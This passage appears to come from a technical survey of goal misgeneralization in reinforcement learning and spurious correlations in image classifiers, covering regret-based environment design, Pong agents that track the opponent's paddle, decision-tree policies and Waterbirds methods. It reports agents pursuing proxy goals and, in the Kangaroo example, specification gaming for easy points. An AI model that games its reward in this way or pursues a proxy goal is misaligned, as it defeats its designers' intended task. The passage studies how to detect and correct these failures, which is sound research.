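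Minimax regret doesn't penalize a wrong goal more than a gap in skill. If the exit-seeker always got stuck in the same ten buildings, an adversary could choose those ten and raise the exit-seeker's regret to 1 as well. Training would then have to cover both those buildings and the ones with misplaced lamps until the agent could reach the exit in all of them.

The theorem's condition is that a policy comes within ε of the best reward in every world. This is much harder than coming within ε on average, and the proof doesn't guarantee that a training method can do it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best under every possible mixture must satisfy the condition, so a weaker condition wouldn't protect against all shifts.

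If an imperfect adversary finds a mixture whose regret is within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. But an adversary that never encounters a misplaced lamp finds no regret in the lamp-seeker, so η is 1 and the guarantee is empty.

### Three mazes

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small games, modelled on ones that Langosco and colleagues had used. In each game, a mouse has 128 steps to earn its reward in a 13-by-13 grid where about a quarter of the squares are walls.

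In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns a point for reaching the cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner, so the proxy goal is reaching that corner. Cheese on a Dish adds a dish, nearly always under the cheese, and an attempt ends when the mouse reaches either one. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, each showing where one kind of object is. The researchers repeated the dish's grid six times and the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to learn. Keys and Chests works like the earlier game, with a point for each chest the mouse opens. The usual mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests.

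The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested every agent on mazes from the distinguishing generator, such as mazes with the cheese in a random place.

They compared three ways of choosing the training mazes:

- Domain randomization draws new mazes from the fixed mixture throughout training.
- Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 mazes. In some rounds it draws new mazes, estimates the agent's regret in them and stores those with the highest estimates, without training on them. In other rounds it trains the agent on stored mazes and updates their estimates.
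- ACCEL does the same, but also makes altered copies of the mazes it has just trained on, applying 12 random edits to each, and stores the copies with high regret.

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could add or remove a wall, or move the mouse's starting point, a key or a chest. They never moved the cheese relative to the corner or the dish, or changed the number of keys. ACCEL could therefore make variants of a distinguishing maze it had already found, but could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

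Both regret methods require a value for the best possible reward in a maze. One estimator calculates it exactly, with an algorithm that finds the shortest path to the cheese. For Keys and Chests, the algorithm compares 21,600 orders of collecting things. Few realistic tasks have an exact solver, so this estimator stands in for a better one that researchers may develop later. The other estimator requires no knowledge of the game and calculates regret as the highest reward the agent has ever earned in that maze minus the agent's latest average there.

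### How rare the exceptions can be

With domain randomization, agents pursued the corner or the keys unless about 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent the error. Agents that learned the wrong goal were still skilled. They scored well in ordinary mazes but went to the corner or the dish instead of the cheese in distinguishing ones.

The 10% figure is well above the 2% that was enough in CoinRun. Going by the paper's settings, a randomization run in Cheese in the Corner used about 1.6 million mazes. With α at 1%, about 16,000 of them had the cheese in a random place, and the agent still learned to go to the corner, so lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation.

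Choosing mazes by regret lowered the share of distinguishing mazes needed. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret method worked at 1%, and some worked at much lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%, or one maze in 100,000. At that rate, a run of ACCEL would draw only about 16 distinguishing mazes from the generator for Cheese in the Corner. The method can succeed with so few because it saves them, makes copies with different walls, and continues training until the agent's regret in them falls.

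Prioritized replay with the estimator based on past scores was the least robust regret method overall. The regret methods trained on distinguishing mazes much more often than the generator produced them, except with that estimator in Keys and Chests. This supports the theory's account of why the methods work. The researchers also varied how many times the dish appeared in the agent's input. Extra copies made agents trained by randomization much more likely to pursue the dish, but the regret methods selected distinguishing mazes at about the same rate and their agents' scores changed little.

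A designer could instead keep randomizing and train for longer. In Cheese on a Dish with α at 0.1%, agents trained by randomization gradually stopped going to the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller values of α, randomization worked less well even after 1.5 billion steps than most regret methods did after 200 million. The regret methods need more computation per step because they also evaluate mazes, so a run took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for randomization.

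The researchers made 122 copies of one maze, each with the cheese in a different square, and tested one agent from each training setup in every copy. Agents trained with better methods or a larger share of distinguishing mazes missed the cheese in fewer copies, but some agents that did well on average still missed it in a few. Theorem 2 rules out such failures for a policy that has reached minimax regret, so these agents had not reached it.

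### When the best score on record is too low

The estimator based on past scores failed badly in Keys and Chests. ACCEL with this estimator did worse than plain randomization.

The estimator can detect a missed opportunity only if the agent has taken it before. Suppose a maze has 3 chests within reach, but the agent spends its time collecting keys and has never opened more than one chest. Its best score and latest average are both 1, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is close to 2. The maze drops out of the store, and the agent gets no further practice in it.

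In the cheese mazes, a mouse on its way to the corner may run into the cheese by accident. That one success sets the maze's highest score at nearly 1, and every later failure in the same maze counts as regret. Opening several chests this way is much less likely, especially when chests are scarce. The ordinary mazes have plenty of chests, so high scores are easier to get and the regret estimates are probably more accurate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that wrong estimates hurt ACCEL more than prioritized replay because ACCEL's edits gave it more freedom to follow them.

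This weakness limits the method's use on goals that take many steps, because an agent with the wrong goal is less likely to achieve the intended one by chance when it requires more steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate agent to estimate the best achievable reward, as Dennis and colleagues did in 2020. But a second agent trained in the same worlds might learn the same proxy. The two would then earn equal rewards, and the estimated regret would be zero.

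### When the generator makes no exceptions

Both regret methods failed in the main experiments when α was exactly zero. The generator never produced a maze with the cheese away from the corner, and ACCEL's edits couldn't create one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried variants of ACCEL with other kinds of edits. In one, the last edit in each set moved the cheese to a random square. With either estimator, this version trained on distinguishing mazes even when α was zero, and it learned the intended goal. In another, the last edit re-drew the cheese's position with the same probabilities as the generator, so the cheese usually went back to the corner. This version did worse than the original ACCEL because editing a rare distinguishing maze nearly always turned it into an ordinary one.

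The success at α = 0 depends at least as much on the edit that moves the cheese as on regret. A designer who writes that edit could have randomized the cheese's position from the start, which would have avoided the problem. Regret would contribute more if the edits were general, such as moving any object to any free square. Only a few of those edits would separate the goal from its proxy, and the adversary would have to find them among thousands of irrelevant changes. The experiments come close to this when α is tiny, but they don't test general edits on a correlation the designers hadn't planned.

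Exceptional mazes can also help when they differ less from the usual pattern. In a further experiment, the exceptional mazes had the cheese only in a small region around the corner, and the researchers tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Randomization did badly whatever the size of the region. The regret methods trained on the exceptional mazes more often and in some cases produced agents that found the cheese wherever it was.

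### Two assumptions

The method requires an adversary that can reach distinguishing worlds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider this realistic because simulators and learned world models can produce a very wide range of situations. Some generators will produce distinguishing worlds by accident, as in the blue lamp example. Others may not. For example, the pipeline behind Agent World Model makes the acting user number 1 in every environment. Prompting a video model for exceptions doesn't guarantee that it will generate them.

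The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing worlds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards are often wrong in rare cases, and this method relies on those cases. In their mazes, a program checks whether the mouse is on the same square as the cheese, so the reward is correct wherever the cheese is. If the reward instead comes from a neural network that has learned the same associations as the generator, training more often in the distinguishing worlds can strengthen the wrong goal.

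Selecting worlds by regret may even favor environments with broken rewards. Suppose the check in one environment passes or fails attempts at random. The highest reward on record will soon be 1, while the average stays near 0.5, so the estimated regret will stay near 0.5 however long the agent trains. Once the agent has mastered most other environments, the store will fill with broken ones. Given how many environments Anthropic flagged in its 2026 review, this could be a serious problem in practice. But a list of environments whose regret stays high might also help reviewers decide which to check first.

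Given both assumptions, nobody has to name the proxy or look at the worlds, which is an advantage over randomization. But a person still has to decide which worlds the generator can produce and how to reward the agent in them.

### Worlds where nobody could do better

The second theorem assumes that the agent observes everything that matters. The mouse sees the whole maze, but most agents see only part of their surroundings. Their regret can stay high even in a world where they are already doing as well as they can.

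*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two corridors that each end in a choice between left and right. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent can't tell which corridor it is in. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one earns -1. The best the agent can do is guess, which earns 0 on average, while a policy given the answer would earn 1, so the agent's regret is 1 and nothing can reduce it. The agent could also train in ordinary mazes, but these are worth 0.9, so its regret there is at most 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret will therefore keep choosing the corridors, and the agent may never learn to solve a maze.

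The same problem weakens the protection against proxy goals. Suppose the blue lamp buildings also include a pair with two identical doors, where the exit is behind the left door in one building and the right door in the other, and the agent can open only one door. No policy can do better across the pair than guessing at random, which gives a regret of 0.5, so no policy's worst-case regret can be below 0.5. An agent that guesses at these doors, and goes to the lamp half the time in well-lit buildings where the lamp is misplaced, has a regret of 0.5 in both cases. Its policy therefore achieves minimax regret, and the adversary can't raise its regret by choosing the buildings that would correct it.

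Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for this situation. The guarantee becomes ε + g, where g is the unavoidable regret in the worst mixture minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. In the example, g is 0.5 if deployment consists of well-lit buildings, so the agent could still lose half the reward under the guarantee.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, works in stages. Once the agent has reached minimax regret, the method freezes its behaviour in every situation that could arise in the worlds the adversary has been choosing. It then removes those worlds from the adversary's options and repeats the search on the rest. In the example, the identical doors would be removed first, and the misplaced lamps would then have the highest remaining regret. Beukman and colleagues prove that the agent's worst-case regret never increases from one stage to the next, either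 overall or in the remaining worlds. In their experiments, ReMiDi kept improving after standard regret training had stopped.

The full procedure runs until the adversaries have chosen every possible world, which Beukman and colleagues consider infeasible in practice. Behaviour fixed in one world can also limit what the agent does in another. If a well-lit building at first looks exactly like one of the fixed worlds, the agent must behave as it did there until it observes a difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest this refinement to address the gap in their guarantee, but they didn't test it on a proxy goal.

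### Scores that don't measure regret

A different criticism is that regret methods often don't measure regret. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined the two scores that UED researchers most often use in its place. Maximum Monte Carlo is the highest reward the agent has earned in a world minus the critic's estimate of the reward to come. Positive value loss measures how far results exceeded the critic's estimates.

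Rutherford and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a target using laser distance readings, then collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100%. In solvable levels, regret should fall as the success rate rises, but Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly. Positive value loss also gave high scores to many levels the robot had already mastered. Much of the training therefore went to levels where the robot had little left to learn. They suspect the cause was the critic, which had to estimate the value of a situation from a limited view. True regret worked well where they could calculate it.

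This finding applies only partly to the maze experiments. Their estimator resembles maximum Monte Carlo but subtracts the agent's actual average reward instead of the critic's estimate, so it avoids the suspected cause. With this estimator, the adversary found distinguishing mazes in two of the three games. The estimator failed in Keys and Chests because of the other term in the formula, the highest recorded reward.

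Rutherford and colleagues replaced regret with a score they call learnability. If the agent solves a level with probability p, the score is

p × (1 − p)

which is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Their method tests the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps the ones with the highest scores and mixes them with new random levels. It did better than randomization, prioritized replay and ACCEL in four sets of tasks, including on the levels where each agent did worst.

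Learnability may be a poor way to find levels that would correct a wrong goal, however. An agent that reliably seeks the lamp always succeeds in ordinary buildings and always fails where the lamp is misplaced. Both kinds of building have zero learnability, so the method doesn't favor the ones where the lamp is misplaced. If the agent reaches the exit by chance in 1% of attempts, learnability is still only 0.0099. The estimator based on past scores would give the same building about 0.99 once it had recorded a success. Learnability works well for building skills because it avoids levels that are too hard, but it also avoids levels that a competent agent consistently fails because it has the wrong goal. Rutherford and colleagues weren't studying proxy goals, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested learnability for this purpose.

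### Prioritized replay inside a learned world model

All of these experiments used levels made by hand-written code. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) instead applied prioritized replay inside a learned world model. For each of seven Procgen games, including CoinRun, they recorded a million steps of play on a fixed set of 200 levels. A third of the play came from expert agents, a third from half-trained ones and a third from random moves. They trained a diffusion model on the recordings to predict the next picture from recent pictures and actions, and another network to predict rewards and when an attempt ends. The agent then learned entirely from play simulated by these two models.

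Each imagined attempt starts from a recorded moment and lasts between 5 and 22 steps. A "world" here is a starting moment and a number of steps. The method stores and replays high-scoring worlds, and sometimes tries a new one at random.

The score depends on the critic's prediction errors. At each step the error is

δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward received, V is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come, and γ discounts later rewards. A positive error means that things went better than the critic had estimated. The score sets negative errors to zero and averages the positive ones over the attempt, giving less weight to errors further ahead. Güzel and colleagues chose positive errors because unexpectedly good results suggest that the agent has something to learn.

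They tested the agents in new levels of the real games. The table gives average rewards over three training runs. The second column shows the best of six methods that learned directly from the recordings, without a world model.

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random choice | World model, prioritized replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
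| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

Prioritized replay raised scores by 16% to 41% compared with random choice in the same world model. This is good evidence that choosing among imagined worlds helps an agent build skills. The skills were still modest, since the agent scored 6.20 in CoinRun, not far above the 5 that a blindfolded policy scores.

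The results provide no evidence about goals, because the coin was at the far right in both the recorded and the test levels of CoinRun. Güzel and colleagues weren't looking for proxy goals.

#### Whether the score would find a misplaced lamp

Even when distinguishing worlds exist, the score may fail to identify them. Suppose a lamp-seeking agent's critic also associates the lamp with reward, and estimates a value of 0.95 just before the agent reaches it. In an ordinary building, the agent then earns 1, so the error is 0.05. Where the lamp is misplaced, the agent earns nothing and the error is about −0.95. This negative error is the clearest available sign that something is wrong, but the score counts it as zero, so the ordinary building scores higher.

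The misplaced lamp would stand out only if the agent came across the real exit by accident, because the reward there would be much higher than the critic predicted. This could well happen in CoinRun, where agents often bump into coins on their way past, but it is less likely when reaching the real goal takes a deliberate detour. Counting the size of the errors in both directions would also catch cases where the reward is lower than predicted, but it would select worlds where the critic is merely unreliable too.

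#### Whether the two assumptions hold

Every attempt starts from a recording, so the adversary's choices depend on what was recorded. If one building in 200 has a misplaced lamp on average, there is a 37% chance that a set of 200 recorded buildings has none. CoinRun's training levels have no misplaced coins. Prioritized replay can repeat a starting moment but can't alter it, so it has the same limit the regret methods had in the mazes when α was zero.

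A learned world model could in principle produce scenes unlike its recordings. When the agent moves past the edge of the recorded picture, the model has to generate what comes next, and it might occasionally put a coin in the middle of a level. But a model trained on recordings in which exits are nearly always under lamps could instead draw an exit beneath a misplaced lamp as the agent approaches, which would turn a distinguishing world into an ordinary one. Nobody appears to have measured how often either happens. Short attempts are also a limitation, because one that starts far from both the lamp and the exit may end before the agent reaches either.

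The reward is the weaker point. Güzel and colleagues' reward network learned from the same recordings as the world model. In recorded CoinRun levels, the character reaches the coin and the end of the level at nearly the same moment, so the network can fit the data equally well by rewarding either one. If an imagined coin appeared in the middle of a level, the network might reward the agent for reaching the end instead of for touching the coin. The second theorem depends on the reward staying correct when the goal moves, as it did when the cheese moved in the mazes.

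The reward network makes ten predictions, and the agent receives their average. A designer could send cases where the predictions disagree to a person or leave them out, but all ten can make the same mistake, as in other ensembles. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a similar failure in a driving agent that plans with a learned world model. The model's imagined futures gradually lost information about obstacles, and disagreement within its ensemble did not reveal this loss. That disagreement scored 0.52 at identifying obstacles, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

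These problems can be partly fixed. An image editor could move the coin in some of the recorded starting pictures, much as ACCEL's edits moved the cheese. Güzel and colleagues mention ACCEL as a method that could work with theirs. People could then label whether the agent succeeded in a few hundred of the edited scenes and add those labels to the reward network's training data. The labellers would need to know what counts as success, but not which feature the agent had been following.

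## Pong: a correlation found by inspecting the policy

Choosing worlds by regret works only if the adversary can reach a world that separates the goal from its proxy. When it can't, researchers can still examine the trained policy to see which features it uses. A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt found an unplanned correlation this way in Pong, an Atari game that has been a standard test in reinforcement learning for more than a decade.

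In Pong, two paddles move up and down on opposite sides of the screen and hit a ball to each other. The game ends when one player has 21 points, so the agent's score, its points minus the opponent's, runs from −21 to 21. The game controls the opponent, whose paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The correlation was 0.996, so the paddle's height accounts for about 99% of the variation in the ball's height.

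An agent can therefore position its own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable cue. As with the coin in CoinRun, the correlation came from ordinary game design choices, and no researcher planted it to test agents.

### Policies made of named objects

Delfosse and colleagues found the cue with agents they call SCoBots, which make each decision in three stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size. The second applies fixed formulas to the list to compute relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. The third uses these relations to choose an action. The researchers trained a small neural network for the third stage, then converted it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

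Tracing the decision tree's tests for one moment in a game of Pong showed that the choice of action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely not on the ball. This prompted a closer look at the opponent's movement, which showed that the opponent's paddle follows the ball.

This did not show in the scores. The SCoBot averaged 17.2 and an ordinary neural agent that learned from the screen image averaged 16.4, both above the usual human reference score of 14.6. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both kinds of agent did about as badly as random play. The neural agent had no tree to read, but reading the SCoBot's tree had led the researchers to a correct guess about it.

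Researchers could already inspect neural agents with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an agent's choice. Maps for the Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agents were playing properly. But an importance map can't show how an agent uses the highlighted parts.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the SCoBot by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The retrained agent scored 17.5 and could also play when the opponent was invisible, because it had learned to hit steep shots that are hard to return. Rewarding an agent for staying level with the ball also stopped it from relying on the opponent. Both fixes are simple, but they require knowing that the agent relies on the opponent's paddle.

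Inspection can uncover faulty rewards too. In the game Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey. But punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so the agents learned to stay there and punch. This is specification gaming, so the remedy was to add a reward for moving towards the joey, not to vary the levels more.

### An opponent that stops moving

Hiding the opponent removes the cue. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) made the cue misleading instead. They held the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball was heading for the agent. The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so they did this by changing numbers in the console's memory while the game ran. This shouldn't make the game harder, since the agent can still see the ball.

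Agents trained on normal Pong fell from 16.0 to −12.6 on the altered game. Agents trained on the altered game from the start reached 18.1, so it is no harder to learn. The comparison matters because a lower score doesn't always mean that an agent relied on a spurious cue. When the researchers removed the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo, agents trained on the original game scored 0, but so did agents trained on the altered version, perhaps because there were no easy points left to find.

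In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues repeated the Pong test with more learning algorithms. The scores in the table are averages of the middle half of the results.

| Player | Normal Pong | Opponent stops after returning the ball |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
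| PPO, seeing only masked objects | 18 | 12 |
| People after brief practice | −15 | −12 |
| Random play | −21 | −21 |

Performance collapsed for agents trained with most of the algorithms but barely changed for IMPALA's agents. Blüml and colleagues suspect that the way IMPALA gathers experience and updates its policy helped, though they didn't test this. Masking out the background also protected the agents considerably, even though the opponent's paddle stayed in view. Agents trained on the same game can therefore rely on different cues, so finding a cue in one agent only suggests that another might use it.

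People are a poor baseline for Pong because they lost heavily in both versions. The comparison is more convincing across the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues tested on both people and agents, making one change to each game. With the change, human scores rose in 13 games, while IMPALA's scores fell by more than half in 10.

High scores had hidden the problem for the same reason as in CoinRun. Researchers usually train and test Atari agents on exactly the same game, and in Pong the opponent always follows the ball.

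### A wrong goal or a lost skill

Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong failure goal misalignment, but the scores alone don't establish that. When the opponent is invisible, the agent loses the information it uses to position its paddle. That is a failure of capability, much like that of Shah and colleagues' agent when its view is turned upside down. The motionless opponent is a better test because the agent can still see the opponent's paddle and could skilfully line up with it while missing the ball. A score of −15 could result from that or from confused play. Recording how closely the agent's paddle follows the opponent's would distinguish the two, but the published results give only scores.

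The tree is stronger evidence because it contains the rule itself. But "line up with the other paddle" is arguably a bad method for returning the ball rather than a different goal. The distinction matters little when searching for hidden correlations, because the same inspection would find either one.

### Training the tree directly

A tree made from a neural network may not behave like the network. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) measured the difference in reward between trained policies and the trees made from them. The gap was about 3.4 standard deviations for trees up to five questions deep and 2.5 for trees up to eight deep. Anything above 0.8 usually counts as large. The paper's own method, SYMPOL, trains the tree directly, so the tree a person reads is the policy that acts. Its gap was close to zero.

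The paper tried SYMPOL on DistShift, a small grid where the agent has to get past lava to reach a goal. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task consistently, using a tree that amounted to two rules: keep an empty square on the left, which makes the agent follow the wall, and don't step into lava. The tree didn't contain the goal's position, but following the wall happens to lead to the goal in this grid. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) presents the same case.

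When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After training with random positions, the agent solved the altered grids, and its new tree included recognising the goal and walking into it. Reading the earlier tree showed what to randomize. But DistShift was designed to test for this kind of failure, so Marton had a good idea of what to look for. Getting stuck is also a loss of capability rather than competent pursuit of a different goal.

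SYMPOL's trees are short enough to read, averaging about 50 nodes in a set of simple control tasks. But they don't always perform well, and in a lunar landing game SYMPOL scored −57, compared with 241 for a neural network. Each question in a tree concerns only one feature, and Marton finds that this works better in grid environments than in tasks involving physical movement.

It suits raw video even less, because a question about the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing to a reader. The SCoBots avoided this by starting from a list of objects, which the researchers' software read from the game's memory. When the researchers made the list less reliable by dropping 5% of objects and shifting the rest by a few pixels, agents with a neural network in the third stage still learned well in eight of nine games. But the list has to include everything relevant, and Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge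 that theirs cannot describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

The list also limits which spurious cues a tree can reveal. If the list leaves out the blue lamp, no question in the tree can be about lamps, but an agent trained on raw video could still rely on them. A list of objects would also be unlikely to include the green colour channel that misled the yellow-line agents.

### COMET: modelling the game instead of the agent

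A researcher could also look for the correlation in the game's own rules. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) introduces COMET, a tool that tries to recover those rules from recorded play. The tool needs both the screen images and the contents of the console's memory.

COMET first detects the objects in each image. It then matches each object's properties to memory cells using symbolic regression, which searches for a simple formula that fits the data. For example, it might find that the ball's height on the screen is the number in one cell minus 14. Next it looks for a formula for how that cell changes, such as adding the number in a second cell at every step. It repeats this for the second cell, and so on until every cell involved has a rule. Finally, a language model labels the cells, and would label the second one as the ball's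 vertical speed.

A correct set of rules would separate cause from correlation by specifying that the opponent's paddle moves in response to the ball and affects the ball only when they touch. An agent that planned with these rules would have no reason to use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

In Pong, COMET recovered the ball's movement correctly but not the opponent's. It used the ball's vertical speed as the opponent's speed, because the two match in the vast majority of steps. The true rule, which compares the heights of the ball and the paddle, is more complicated, and the search is biased toward simple formulas. The same near-perfect correlation had misled the agents, and COMET was meant to avoid that mistake.

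Dillies and colleagues propose letting COMET change the ball's speed and check whether the opponent's rule changes with it. They made changes like this by hand to check the recovered rules, but had not yet built them into the tool. They also propose having a language model choose the most sensible rule.

COMET needs access to the game's memory, which limits where it could help. A similar search could work on procedural code and the databases in Agent World Model, because they store positions and records as separate values. But a learned world model like Genie 3 has no memory cell that holds the height of a ball.

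### What a person still has to decide

Software could automate parts of this process by listing the features that a policy depends on, disturbing each one in turn, and reporting which changes lower the score. In Pong, this would flag the opponent's paddle. It would also flag the ball, since an agent that can't see the ball should do worse. Only someone who knows what the game is about can tell which of these dependences is a mistake.

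The answer also depends on where people will use the agent. Following the opponent works against an opponent that always follows the ball, and even a good player watches the other paddle to decide where to aim. A language model that had read the game's manual could perhaps make this judgement in Pong. The judgement would be harder in an unfamiliar task, where the model may have learned the same associations as the agent.

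Even with a person involved, inspecting the policy takes far less work than inspecting the worlds. The person reads one tree instead of watching thousands of games, and the tree shows which of the correlated features affected the agent's behaviour.

Testing whether an agent relies on a suspected cue has also become quicker. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds et al., 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games as open code, so a researcher can change a game's rules in a few lines instead of searching for the right memory cell. Training an agent for 100 million steps on one graphics processor takes less than an hour from images and less than 17 minutes from lists of objects. A researcher can therefore alter the game, test the agent and train a corrected one in a single working session.

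### Looking inside neural agents

Most capable agents are neural networks that nobody can rewrite as a short decision tree, so researchers must interpret the network itself. Work on game agents has produced real findings, but they are easy to misread. The CoinRun agent's critic assigned high value to the end wall, but its actor just moved right. Parts of the maze agent's network tracked the cheese, but the agent often went to the corner. In Pong, importance maps highlighted the ball for agents that couldn't play without seeing the opponent.

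In each case, the network contained information that the agent didn't act on. Finding a representation of the goal inside an agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent pursues it. Moving the cheese or stopping the opponent's paddle is a more direct test, and internal analysis is most useful for suggesting what to change.

A tool that translated a language model's internal activity into text could help in the same way. If the internal activity of an agent trained in Agent World Model repeatedly translated as "the most recent entry", a developer could shuffle the dates in the database and see whether the agent began to choose the wrong records. A mistaken translation would do little harm, because this test would show whether the agent relied on the dates.

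## Waterbirds: finding spurious correlations without labels

In Pong, researchers found the misleading cue by reading the agent's rules. Researchers who study image classifiers have tried to find such cues without this step. Their methods use the correct answers and a trained network's behaviour to search the training data for examples that break a spurious correlation. The usual test is Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the type of bird nearly always matches the background.

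Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds in 2020 by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. A classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The table gives the group sizes from *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) and the test accuracy after ordinary training from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

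| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |

Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, is 97.3%, and worst-group accuracy is 72.6%. The 240 exceptions make up 5% of the training images, so α is 0.05, ten times its value for the blue lamp.

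*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tested one trained classifier on 1,000 images after covering the parts the classifier had treated as foreground. With just the background visible, it classified 91% and 97% of images correctly in two groups, but only 30% and 35% in the other two. Guessing would give 50%, so the background misled the classifier in those last two groups.

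The direct remedy uses group labels, such as "waterbird on a land background". A method called Group DRO trains the classifier to reduce its loss in whichever group is currently worst:

minimize over θ: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

This raises worst-group accuracy to 91.4%, but someone has to label the background of every training image. For the 1,000 buildings, that would mean recording where the lamp hangs in each one.

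### Treating mistakes as the exceptions

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for the training images. It first trains a classifier briefly in the ordinary way and collects the training images that this classifier gets wrong. The classifier has usually learned the background by this point, so its mistakes should include many of the images whose background doesn't match the bird. If it trained for too long, it could memorise those images and leave no mistakes to collect. The method then trains a new classifier on the whole set, with the collected images repeated many times.

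Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.6% to 86.7%. The collected images included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19% of the collection but only 1.2% of the training set. However, more than half of the collection was waterbirds on water, which follow the spurious correlation. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues suspect that the first classifier often got these wrong because waterbirds of any kind were rare. Removing the waterbirds on water from the collection lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so the method works partly by correcting this separate imbalance.

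Garg and colleagues derive how many of the mistakes will be exceptions. Suppose the first classifier follows the background except in a small share of cases, ε. It is then wrong on a share ε of the ordinary images and 1 − ε of the exceptions, so the share of exceptions among its mistakes is

(1 − ε)α / [ε(1 − α) + (1 − ε)α]

With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, exceptions would make up 72% of the mistakes. In the experiment they made up about 46%, because the classifier didn't follow the background as closely as the calculation assumes.

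### Inferring the groups

Other methods estimate the missing group labels. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) introduced GEORGE, which trains an ordinary classifier and then, within each class, clusters the images by the network's internal features. If these features differ between waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, the two groups should fall into separate clusters. GEORGE then runs Group DRO with the clusters as groups. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 76.2%.

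*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) presents EIIL, a method that searches for a way to split the data that exposes a classifier's weakness. For example, if a classifier labels every water scene a waterbird and every land scene a landbird, the split could put the images where bird and background match in one set and the exceptions in another. The classifier would always be right on the first set and always wrong on the second.

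For a classifier that relied only on the bird, a given output should mean the same thing in both sets. If Φ(x) is the classifier's output for image x, y is the correct label, and e₁ and e₂ are the two sets, this condition is

E[y | Φ(x), e₁] = E[y | Φ(x), e₂]

EIIL keeps the classifier fixed and gives each image a probability of belonging to the first of two sets. It adjusts these probabilities to violate the condition as strongly as possible, then trains a new classifier that must do well on both sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7%. In the same study, Group DRO reached 84.6% using the true labels.

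The search depends on the first classifier having learned the wrong feature. Creager and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits whose colour was a spurious cue, with some labels deliberately wrong. When more than 20% of the labels were wrong, colour predicted the label better than shape did, so the first classifier learned colour and EIIL worked. When fewer than 10% were wrong, the first classifier learned shape, the correct feature, and EIIL's new classifier did badly.

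### Current scores and the labels behind them

By 2026, the best published scores on Waterbirds exceeded 90%. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by how they use group labels. The table combines its figures with two from Garg and colleagues.

| Use of group labels | Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 74.9% |
| None | Neural classification trees | 88.0% |
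| None | XRM | 88.1% |
| None | ExMap | 92.5% |
| Choosing settings | EIIL | 78.7% |
| Choosing settings | Just Train Twice | 86.7% |
| Choosing settings | AFR | 90.4% |
| Refitting the last layer and choosing settings | DFR | 92.9% |
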